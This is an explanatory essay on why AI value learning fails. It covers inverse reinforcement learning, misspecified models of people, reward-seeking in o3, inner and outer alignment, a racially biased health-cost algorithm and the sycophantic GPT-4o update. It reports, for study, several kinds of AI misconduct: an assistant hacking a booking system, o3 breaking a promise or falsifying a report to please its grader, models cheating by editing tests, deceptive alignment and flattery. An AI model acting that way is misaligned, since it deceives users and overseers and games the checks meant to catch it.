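Even with the right goal and plenty of answers from the right people, the cultural service still needs a method for turning those answers into a working system. The method may rest on wrong assumptions about how people choose, produce a system that pursues good grades instead of good programmes, or fail to find a good programme.

### Preference or default?

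Each week, the city's subscription form offers a heritage concert and an unfamiliar one, with the heritage concert already ticked. One resident goes to the heritage concert nine weeks out of ten. Estimating how much this resident prefers heritage is a task for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that explains someone's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the system learns behaviour that earns it.

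The service therefore needs a model of how wants lead to choices. A common one, noisy rationality, assumes that people make random mistakes, but fewer of them when one option is much better. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If d is the reward of the heritage concert minus that of the unfamiliar one, the odds of choosing heritage are e^d, so

d = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

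Another model adds a default bias, b, which is the pull of whichever concert the form has ticked:

d + b = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

If b is 2.2, then d is 0 and the resident has no preference. If b is 3, the resident prefers the unfamiliar concert by 0.8 but usually doesn't get round to changing the form. Every combination of b and d that adds up to 2.2 predicts a 90% chance of heritage, so more weeks with the same form cannot show which combination is right.

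We can calculate the harm from a wrong assumption. Suppose residents really have no preference, so the true value of a season without practice sessions is √h + √u. The service uses e^d as the ratio of the two weights in its concave formula.

| Default bias the service assumes | Preference for heritage it infers (d) | Season it chooses | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 99 heritage, 1 unfamiliar | 10.95 |
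| 1 | 1.2 | 92 heritage, 8 unfamiliar | 12.42 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 60 heritage, 40 unfamiliar | 14.07 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 50 heritage, 50 unfamiliar | 14.14 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 17 heritage, 83 unfamiliar | 13.23 |

Ignoring the bias loses more than a fifth of the value, while slightly underestimating it loses almost nothing, because small errors in the weights have little effect under the concave formula.

The service can learn more by ticking the unfamiliar concert by default instead. If the default biases the choice equally in either direction, the logarithm of the odds of choosing heritage becomes d − b. If the resident then changes the form and picks heritage 60% of the time, d − b is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Combining this with the earlier equation gives a preference, d, of 1.3 and a bias, b, of 0.9.

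This calculation still treats the pull of the default as a mistake. The resident may instead enjoy leaving the decision to the city. The pull would then be part of what the resident wants, and the service should keep ticking a box. Both explanations predict the same choices on every possible form.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's skills and biases. They assume that the learning system already knows what the person would do in every situation, which is the best possible evidence it could have.

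Some ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless, such as whether every reward should be twice as large. Observing people in more situations can resolve other ambiguity, as with the heritage concerts that always fell on a Saturday. But even a system that has observed people in every situation may still be unable to distinguish what they want from their mistakes.

The one-line proof is that, for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is, so the behaviour is consistent with any reward. Each of the following descriptions fits everything the resident does or ever would do.

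| What the resident wants | How the resident chooses |
|---|---|
| Heritage concerts, to some extent | Fairly well, with a pull towards the default |
| The exact opposite | By applying the same planner to the opposite of those wants |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits |
| To avoid everything they do | As badly as possible |

A system that made no assumptions about planners could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever such a system does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss any system could cause.

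When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Applying the planner to the reward in any correct pair produces the person's full behaviour, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd descriptions in the last three rows are almost as simple as the behaviour because they add only a line or two of code to a record of it. The second row is about as simple as the first because it adds only two minus signs.

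The sensible description is probably longer because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it applies, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour the absurd descriptions. This last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and change their minds about it. The proven parts also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible description is very short.

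People work out each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, to do this, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a mistake and which wants are plausible. In the concert example, one such assumption is that a tick on a form does not make a concert better for the resident. If we also assume that the pull is equally strong in both directions, the answer of 1.3 follows from the choices.

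The service could ask residents whether they see the default as a nuisance or a help. Trusting their answers is also a normative assumption, though a more attractive one than assuming that people never make systematic mistakes. It has limits, because people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Evidence about how a person reasons might also help reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds those cards. Her reasoning would differ between the two cases even though her action is the same. To use that reasoning as evidence, an observer would have to know which processes in her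 brain represent "probability of winning", which again takes assumptions.

The problem is worse when the system can influence people. An advertising system might manipulate people into buying a product and then treat the sales as evidence that they like it. Similarly, the service could keep heritage as the default because residents seem to prefer it, then count next year's bookings as confirmation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that giving people new, easily satisfied wants can even increase a system's expected reward if it assigns a small probability to those wants being genuine.

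The theorem does not make learning values hopeless, because nobody designing a cultural programme would seriously consider the possibility that residents choose as badly as possible. Learning values is harder when several reasonable assumptions fit the evidence but lead to different programmes, as the two readings of the default do.

### Ordinary mistakes about people

Systems that learn from behaviour usually consider only a few models of how people choose, and all of them may be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe several errors that can result. If a system assumes that people know everything relevant, it may conclude that someone who walked to a café and found it closed wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it.

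Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work costs her 1 unit, and she gets an unknown reward R for finishing, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it, but Alice waits until the last day. They simulated what two systems would infer about R as the days passed.

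One system assumed that Alice was rational apart from random errors. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that R was below 1, meaning that the paper was not worth the effort to her. When she finally wrote it, the system attributed the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. The other system also considered that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives immediate effort so much weight that starting tomorrow always looks better than starting today. Because it considered this possibility, it never became wrongly confident that R was below 1, although it had no more evidence than the first system.

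A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about their goals. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the person's plan could predict all 100, but if small errors in the details of the plan make it wrong on two days, it scores 98, lower than the model with the wrong goal.

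More detailed observation might reveal the plan, since someone studying for an exam reads differently from someone reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans agree, but note that deeper models do not always predict better. For a long time, programs that treated language as a chain of words predicted text better than programs that used grammatical structure. Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying special attention to the predictions most closely tied to what a person wants, which in this example are those for day 100.

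The same kind of mistake can occur when people rate a system's work. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines a user asking an AI assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. The rating is good evidence that the user wanted a table, but a method that assumes the user saw everything will also treat it as approval of the hacking. A better method would account for what the user could see, which requires a model of what the user believed.

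Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards because it did not know that anyone cared about it. Current language models have a lot of common sense about such cases, but she now worries that developers have no reliable way to make that knowledge the target of training. Asking the model directly is promising, but in one of her examples a model called an action wrong when asked to explain its answer and approved of it when asked only for yes or no. Developers therefore still train models on rewards, and a model can learn to pursue the reward instead of what it knows people want.

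### Learning to please the grader

Suppose a panel of residents accurately grades draft programmes written by a language model. A model that aims for good programmes and a model that aims for the panel's approval will write the same drafts and get the same grades. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, which is the person, program or other model that scores its outputs.

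Varied examples help less here than they did in CoinRun, because every new training task also has a grader. A model that seeks approval still gets full marks if it correctly predicts what the grader will approve. The two models behave differently when nobody is grading or when the grader can't see a problem. For example, if the panel judges only the brochure, the model that seeks approval has no reason to check that the dance teachers are available.

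What a system learns to pursue also depends on what stands out during training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features shaped how the agents' goals carried over to these environments. In programming tasks, the tests that determine the score are often among the most salient features, so a system may easily learn to target the grader.

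Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They could not rely on stating the grader's preference in a prompt, because models may recognise this as a test. One model chose what users wanted and explained that graders would reward this choice.

The researchers instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented the preferences as facts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task by any means and company leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described an AI system acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

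Describing two opposing preferences was essential because, in early trials with only one, models often assumed that everyone else shared it. A model that started using single quotation marks after learning that the grader liked them might have been trying to please its users, assuming that they had the same preference.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only with that tool. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

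| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Believed the grader rewards honesty and leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore far more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. In one run that the researchers selected, it recalled that the company's leaders regarded a broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, promised not to use the tool, and then used it. A second honesty test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, also showed a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

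Models already have strong habits about honesty, which makes it an awkward trait for measuring influence, so the researchers also used neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader's influence with that of users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law in 14 kinds of programming task. On average, the grader's influence grew during training relative to the other three, while their influence relative to one another changed much less. If the later versions had simply absorbed all the documents better, those other differences should have grown too. However, the grader's influence grew unevenly, and the evidence was mixed in some kinds of task.

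The method also gave sensible results on two models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained both on tasks where they learned to cheat by changing the tests. In one style comparison, this training raised the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The researchers could not have learned this from cheating rates alone, because a model may learn one way to cheat without developing a general tendency to please graders.

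### What the experiments leave open

The results for o3 come from a single training run without safety training, so they may not apply to the model that OpenAI released or to other companies' models. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The measure also does not distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it for another reason, such as to avoid being changed.

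The experiments also do not show that accurate grading would produce the same tendency. The graders in the o3 run may sometimes have rewarded behaviour that the developers did not want. If so, the objective was partly at fault, because training on it would have favoured models that prioritised satisfying the grader.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a small replication done during a training course, vigji (2026) found no effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had less training that encourages reward-seeking. The method may also have failed to work on this model, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before it worked reliably. They warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret. The two studies together are evidence that reinforcement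 learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

The difference between models may come from how varied their training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

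Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks, and each task where a habit helps multiplies the odds of the model using that habit by 1.001. If there are 100 equally common kinds of task, a trick that helps with only one kind gets 100 boosts, which raise its odds by about 10%. Working out what the grader wants helps with every kind, so it gets 10,000 boosts, which raise its odds about 22,000-fold. If all the tasks were of the kind the trick helps with, both habits would get the same boosts, and whichever was more likely at the start would stay ahead.

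*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate, and the rarer it is, the more variety this takes.

Working out what the user wants also helps with every kind of task, so the same arithmetic applies to it. Variety in tasks can therefore explain why general strategies replace narrow tricks, but not why a model would seek reward instead of trying to be helpful. Reward-seeking has an advantage if graders sometimes reward the wrong thing, if it was more common at the start, or if it is easier to learn. Apollo Research tested its framework on several training pipelines and models, but understanding how a trait spreads does not show which traits a particular commercial model has.

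### A model that is too simple

A learning method can also fail because the model it trains cannot represent the goal. Suppose the service offers some works with an introductory talk and some without. Residents like a talk before an unfamiliar work but find it tedious before a heritage work they already know. The service has thousands of ratings for each kind of evening and fits a simple model to them. The model starts from a base score, then adds a fixed number of points if the work is unfamiliar and another fixed number if there is a talk.

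| Evening | Residents' average rating | Simple model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage work without a talk | 8 | 5.75 |
| Heritage work with a talk | 4 | 6.25 |
| Unfamiliar work without a talk | 4 | 6.25 |
| Unfamiliar work with a talk | 9 | 6.75 |

These predictions, with a base of 5.75 and half a point added for each feature, are the best this model can make. Its lowest prediction is for the second-best evening, and more ratings would not change that. Adding a fourth number that applies only when an unfamiliar work comes with a talk would fix the problem. The model could then start from a base of 8, subtract 4 for an unfamiliar work, subtract 4 for a talk and add 9 when both occur, which matches all four ratings.

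The weighted sum that sorted people's social media feeds has the same limitation, so someone who enjoys tradition only when it comes with novelty cannot express that preference with its sliders.

Large neural networks can easily represent such combinations, which removes one cause of failure. But compared with smaller networks, they can also represent more wrong goals that fit their training, including pleasing the grader.

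### A search that stops too early

Even a correct objective is of little use if the optimiser cannot find a good solution. Suppose foreign theatre companies will come to the city only if it books at least ten unfamiliar works. If it books fewer, the slots for those works stay empty. The service's software starts with 100 heritage works, which have a value of 10. It replaces one work at a time and keeps a change only if the value rises.

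Replacing one heritage work leaves 99 and an empty slot, so the value falls to 9.95 and the software undoes the change. Every other single replacement has the same result, so the search stops at 100 heritage works. Replacing ten works at once would have raised the value to √90 + √10, or 12.65. From there, single replacements would have led to the best season, with 50 of each and a value of 14.14. The software could avoid this by trying larger changes or starting from several different seasons.

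A related weakness of reinforcement learning is that a system learns only from what it tries. If a good strategy comes up once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 attempts will not include it. In that case, even a perfectly accurate reward for the strategy has no effect.

Common strategies also have an advantage over rare ones. Suppose a system chooses between two strategies and uses the better one a share p of the time. Under a basic form of reinforcement learning, the speed at which training strengthens the better strategy is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is about 25 times slower when p is 1% than when p is 50%. If the better strategy starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, it takes about 93 times as long to reach 50%, and developers may have stopped training by then. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores such "rich-get-richer" effects.

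*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues for guiding what models try during training, since rewards can only reinforce motivations that come up. A limited search can therefore also protect against bad strategies. If a model never tries to work out what its grader will reward, training cannot reinforce that behaviour. But developers cannot rely on this protection, because in tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, both the early and late versions of o3 reasoned openly about their graders in about 30% of runs.

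## Telling the three sources apart

A city that is unhappy with its cultural season could rewrite the objective, survey more residents or buy better software. The right choice depends on what went wrong, and the city often can't tell that from the programme alone. Researchers have classified the possible causes in several ways, and each classification highlights something the others leave out.

### Where in the process things went wrong

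The distinction between a wrong goal, limited data and a wrong learning method comes from Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 proposed sorting accidents by the design step that failed. They define an accident as a harmful result that the designer did not intend. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that maximising it causes harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess in an office might switch off its camera instead of cleaning.

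The designer may instead know the correct objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object it finds. Or the objective may be correct, but the system may act badly because its training data are scarce or poorly chosen, or its model is too simple. For example, the robot might use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked well on a factory floor.

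These classes do not match the three sources one to one. The last class combines limited data with one kind of wrong means of learning. An objective that is too expensive to check can lead to limited data, if the designer trains on a few careful judgements, or to a wrong goal, if the designer trains on a cheap signal such as visible dirt. In the second case, the robot can score well by sweeping dirt under the rug. Many developers probably end up with a proxy in this way, even though they know what they want.

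Amodei and colleagues also include harm done while a system is still learning, such as when a robot experiments with a wet mop near an electrical outlet. The three sources do not cover this because they concern what a system does after training. A service that cancelled all its dance classes for a year to test whether people objected could do lasting damage, even if it learned the right lesson.

### Outer and inner alignment

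*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers intend. Inner alignment means that the trained system's own objective matches the training objective.

The problem of inner alignment arises only if the system has an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues say a system has one only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score high on some internal criterion. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would do so. The cap itself does no searching, and neither do most image classifiers.

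In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. The reward was correct, so this is a failure of inner alignment if the agent is an optimiser. It is also a case of limited data, like the coin that was always at the end of the level, because some blue doors in training would have separated the two goals. Inner alignment covers failures of both data and method, so a developer who knows only that a failure is "inner" does not know whether to fix the data or the method.

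Looking inside a system can reveal differences that its training behaviour hides. A system that searches for red objects and one that follows fixed habits may behave identically in every training maze. In a new maze, the searching system can find routes that nobody has seen, which makes its wrong goal more dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a system scores well on the training objective only because doing so serves some other aim.

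CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises the researcher Alex Turner's objection to a common plan for building AI systems. The plan is to capture what people want very precisely in a training objective, then make the system care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. A developer who rejects the plan can still ask whether a particular failure came from the reward or from what the system learned.

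### Errors in learning

The closest match to the three sources comes from statistics. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) criticise the common belief that training produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. They list three errors that prevent this. Approximation error occurs when no model of the chosen type can represent the best solution. Estimation error occurs when the model learns from a sample that differs from the situations it will face. Optimisation error occurs when training stops before it finds the best model for that sample. Misspecification, the gap between the objective and what the developer wants, is in addition to these three errors.

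Estimation error corresponds to limited data, while approximation and optimisation errors are two ways the learning method can be wrong. The list has no separate category for a method that wrongly infers what people want, such as one that treats a default on a form as a preference.

Maier and colleagues also discuss models that change the people they learn from. A recommendation system can change its users' tastes, so a sample that was representative at launch may not stay representative.

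### Whose goal, and who can check

All these classifications place the fault in the technical process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems from 2016 with real cases to find what this approach leaves out. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, where a principal, such as a company's shareholders, delegates a task to an agent, such as a manager.

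In LaCroix's account, misalignment varies along three axes. The objectives axis is how well the system's objective captures the principal's goal. The information axis is how much the principal can find out about the system, including whether anyone can verify its results, observe how it works or judge its abilities in advance. The principals axis concerns whose goals count, and these people may include developers, customers and people who never chose to use the system.

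LaCroix links the objectives axis to outer alignment and the information axis to inner alignment. The second link is only approximate, because inner alignment concerns what a system pursues, while the information axis mostly concerns what people can know about the system. A planning program could pursue the right goal or the wrong one whether or not people could tell which it was pursuing.

The principals axis has no counterpart in the other classifications. A system can be accurate and transparent and still benefit one group while harming another. The city's objective might suit the council and the tourist office but not the dancers, so someone must decide whose standard defines a good season before anyone can call the goal wrong. LaCroix concludes that alignment is ultimately a question of governance. That seems right for disputes about whose goals count, but an institution that settles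 such a dispute still needs to know whether the problem lies in its survey or its software.

| Classification | Wrong goal | Limited data | Wrong learning means | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Wrong objective function | Objective too expensive to check often; poor training data | Model that is too simple | Harm during learning |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Outer alignment | Inner alignment, if the system is an optimiser | Inner alignment, if the system is an optimiser | Whether the system has its own objective |
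| Maier and colleagues | Misspecification | Estimation error | Approximation and optimisation errors | Systems that change the people they learn from |
| LaCroix | Objectives axis | Part of the information axis | Part of the information axis | Whose goals count and who can check |

### Splitting up the city's loss

When the true value is known, the loss can be divided between the three sources. The total loss is the true value of the best outcome minus the true value of what the system does. It is the sum of three gaps:

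- from the best outcome to the optimum of the stated objective (wrong goal)
- from there to the optimum of the objective as learned from data (limited data)
- from there to what the system does (wrong learning means)

Suppose the cultural service again leaves practice sessions out of its objective and uses a survey to set the weights of the other two activities. Residents consider these two equally important, so the objective should be √h + √u. But the survey mostly reaches members of the historical society, so the service gets 2√h + √u. Its software starts from last year's 40 heritage works, 20 unfamiliar works and 40 practice sessions. It exchanges one slot at a time, choosing the exchange that raises this learned objective most, and stops after 20 exchanges.

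| Season | Heritage | Unfamiliar | Practice | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.32 | |
| Optimum of the stated objective | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.14 | 3.18 |
| Optimum of the learned objective | 80 | 20 | 0 | 13.42 | 0.73 |
| What the software produces | 60 | 20 | 20 | 16.69 | −3.27 |

The stated objective alone would cause a loss of 3.18, but the total loss is only 0.63, so a manager might conclude that nothing is seriously wrong. A complete search would remove every practice session because the objective omits them. The current software stops halfway to that point, which hides the fault in the objective. If the service buys better software next year, the true value will fall from 16.69 to 13.42, and the new software will seem to be at fault even though it does its job better than the old one.

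The last gap is negative only because it measures true value. On the stated objective, the software's season scores 12.22 and the optimum of the learned objective scores 13.42, so stopping early loses 1.20. Maier and colleagues measure their three errors on the stated objective and treat all of them as zero or more. That is correct for approximation and estimation errors, but optimisation error can still be negative. If the search had started from 50 heritage and 50 unfamiliar works and stopped at 65 and 35, it would have scored 13.98, more than the 13.42 from a complete search. Developers sometimes stop training early for this reason.

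The sizes of the gaps also depend on the order in which one calculates them, so they don't measure a fixed contribution from each source. The gap from the skewed survey is 0.73 when the objective omits practice sessions, but 0.95 when the objective includes them and the survey gives them the same weight as unfamiliar works.

### Changing one part at a time

A real service could not calculate these gaps, because nobody knows the true value of a season. It could still change one part, hold the others fixed and judge the result by an independent measure. For example, it could show a random sample of residents full descriptions of two seasons, including the practice sessions, and ask which they prefer. The original survey would not work as a measure because it does not cover practice sessions.

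The next table gives the true value for each combination of the two objectives, two surveys and two kinds of search. Both searches start from last year's season.

| Objective and survey | Search that stops after 20 exchanges | Complete search |
|---|---|---|
| Omits practice, skewed survey | 16.69 | 13.42 |
| Omits practice, representative survey | 17.12 | 14.14 |
| Includes practice, skewed survey | 16.69 | 16.37 |
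| Includes practice, representative survey | 17.32 | 17.32 |

If the service keeps its survey and weak software and only adds practice sessions to the objective, the season stays the same, because the first 20 exchanges are the same under both objectives. The service would wrongly conclude that omitting practice sessions did not matter. With a complete search, the same correction raises the true value from 13.42 to 16.37. A test for a wrong goal therefore needs strong optimisation, preferably on paper or in a simulation so that no real classes are lost.

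If a better search makes the season worse, something is wrong with the learned objective, but the fault could be in the formula or the survey. When the survey is skewed, complete search lowers the value slightly even if the formula includes practice sessions. To tell which is at fault, the service has to repeat the comparison with a representative survey. The drop then disappears if the formula includes practice sessions and remains if it omits them.

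When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, as they did when every heritage work was on a Saturday, swapping the survey sample or the software does not show which one is right.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

The clearest real example of such a test comes from American healthcare. Hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme.

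At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

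The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. This is evidence against two of the three possible sources of the problem, namely data that included too few Black patients and a method that handled their records badly.

Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because of barriers to getting care. An accurate cost prediction therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are. More data of the same kind would make the cost prediction more accurate but would not correct this underestimate.

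Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
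| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled, even though the models were similar by most measures of accuracy and any of them might have looked like a reasonable choice.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the same sample, predictors and training process, but changed the target from cost to a combination of cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

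Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the goal was wrong. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the new target includes a prediction of health and success was measured by counting health conditions. Blood tests, which the researchers used to examine the original score, would have been a more independent check on the new one.

Better data can do harm when the target is wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to study the effects of predictor choice. Suppose patients who live far from a hospital are as ill as others but use less care. Adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but make it worse at finding the patients who need help.

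On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, the company behind the algorithm. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that the departments told the company to prove the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that the letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". The researchers and the manufacturer agreed to keep working on better measures of health.

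Later researchers have looked for ways to detect a biased target before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares the same three targets using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased one.

Whether cost was the wrong goal also depends on whose goal it was. An earlier summary of the research, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), notes that the algorithm served hospitals and insurers well if they cared about costs. It served society badly because society also cares about health. LaCroix's principals axis describes this difference between the groups.

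### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The evidence is less clear for an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

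On this explanation, the goal was wrong because its weights were wrong. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for users' ratings, the candid reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Only the weights have changed, and the main signal still has the larger one.

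Limited data may have contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. If users would regret their thumbs-up a month later, the ratings measure the wrong thing, and collecting them from every user would not help. If users who rate responses like flattery more than those who don't, the sample is unrepresentative. OpenAI does not report which is the case.

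Of the three sources, wrong learning has the least support. According to OpenAI, users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers, so the model learned behaviour that its training rewarded. It may also have carried the habit of agreeing into conversations unlike those in training, but OpenAI gives no evidence about this.

Withdrawing the update did not settle the question, because it reversed several changes at once, including some to the model's memory of users and its training data. A better test would retrain the model without the thumbs reward and keep everything else the same. Another version could keep the reward but use ratings from a random sample of users. OpenAI could then compare how much each version flatters people. But OpenAI found that each change had looked beneficial individually, so the fault may lie in the combination, and removing any one of several changes might have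 been enough to fix it.

OpenAI also had no independent measure of the problem before the release. It tried the update on a small number of users, but the usual metrics for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training, so a good result was weak evidence. Some expert testers, whose impressions were more independent, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI has said it will add one.

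### When the sources blur

Reward models make it harder to tell a wrong goal from limited data. If most of the ratings come from members of the historical society, a reward model will overrate heritage works. The people who train the model have a limited-data problem, but those who then use it to plan seasons have a wrong goal, because the model is their objective. Maier and colleagues therefore describe estimation error as a second source of misspecification.

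Even experts use the terms inconsistently. The earlier summary of the health research says that the root cause was the objective function, not the underlying data, but the full article by Obermeyer and colleagues recommends changing the data, "specifically, the labels". Both describe the same repair, which kept the patients' records and changed what the model had to predict. LaCroix addresses police software that predicts crime from past arrests under two axes. One passage treats the arrest records as a poor proxy on the objectives axis, and another places the bias in collecting them on the information axis.

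*Pop quiz*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that people should stop sorting failures into outer and inner misalignment. Its author gave more than ten alignment researchers a story about an AI system that writes code. Programmers reward it for useful changes and never misjudge one during training. Once in use, the system forces people to spend their days approving useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. In a second version, the system realises it is being trained and writes useful code only to win the programmers' trust. Almost all of them called this inner misalignment, although the second story only adds details to the first.

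The essay attributes part of the difficulty to an unclear objective. The objective might be to write code that a programmer judges useful, or to get a programmer's approval by any means. These two objectives differ only in situations that never came up in training. A commenter adds that the rewards people would have given in those situations cannot have influenced the trained system, so they are a poor basis for classifying its failure.

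*Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests asking whether a failure came mainly from incorrect rewards in training or from how the system generalised. *Pop quiz* replies that there is often no single main cause. In the city example, the missing term, the skewed survey and the early stop all affect the season's outcome, and the early stop improves it.

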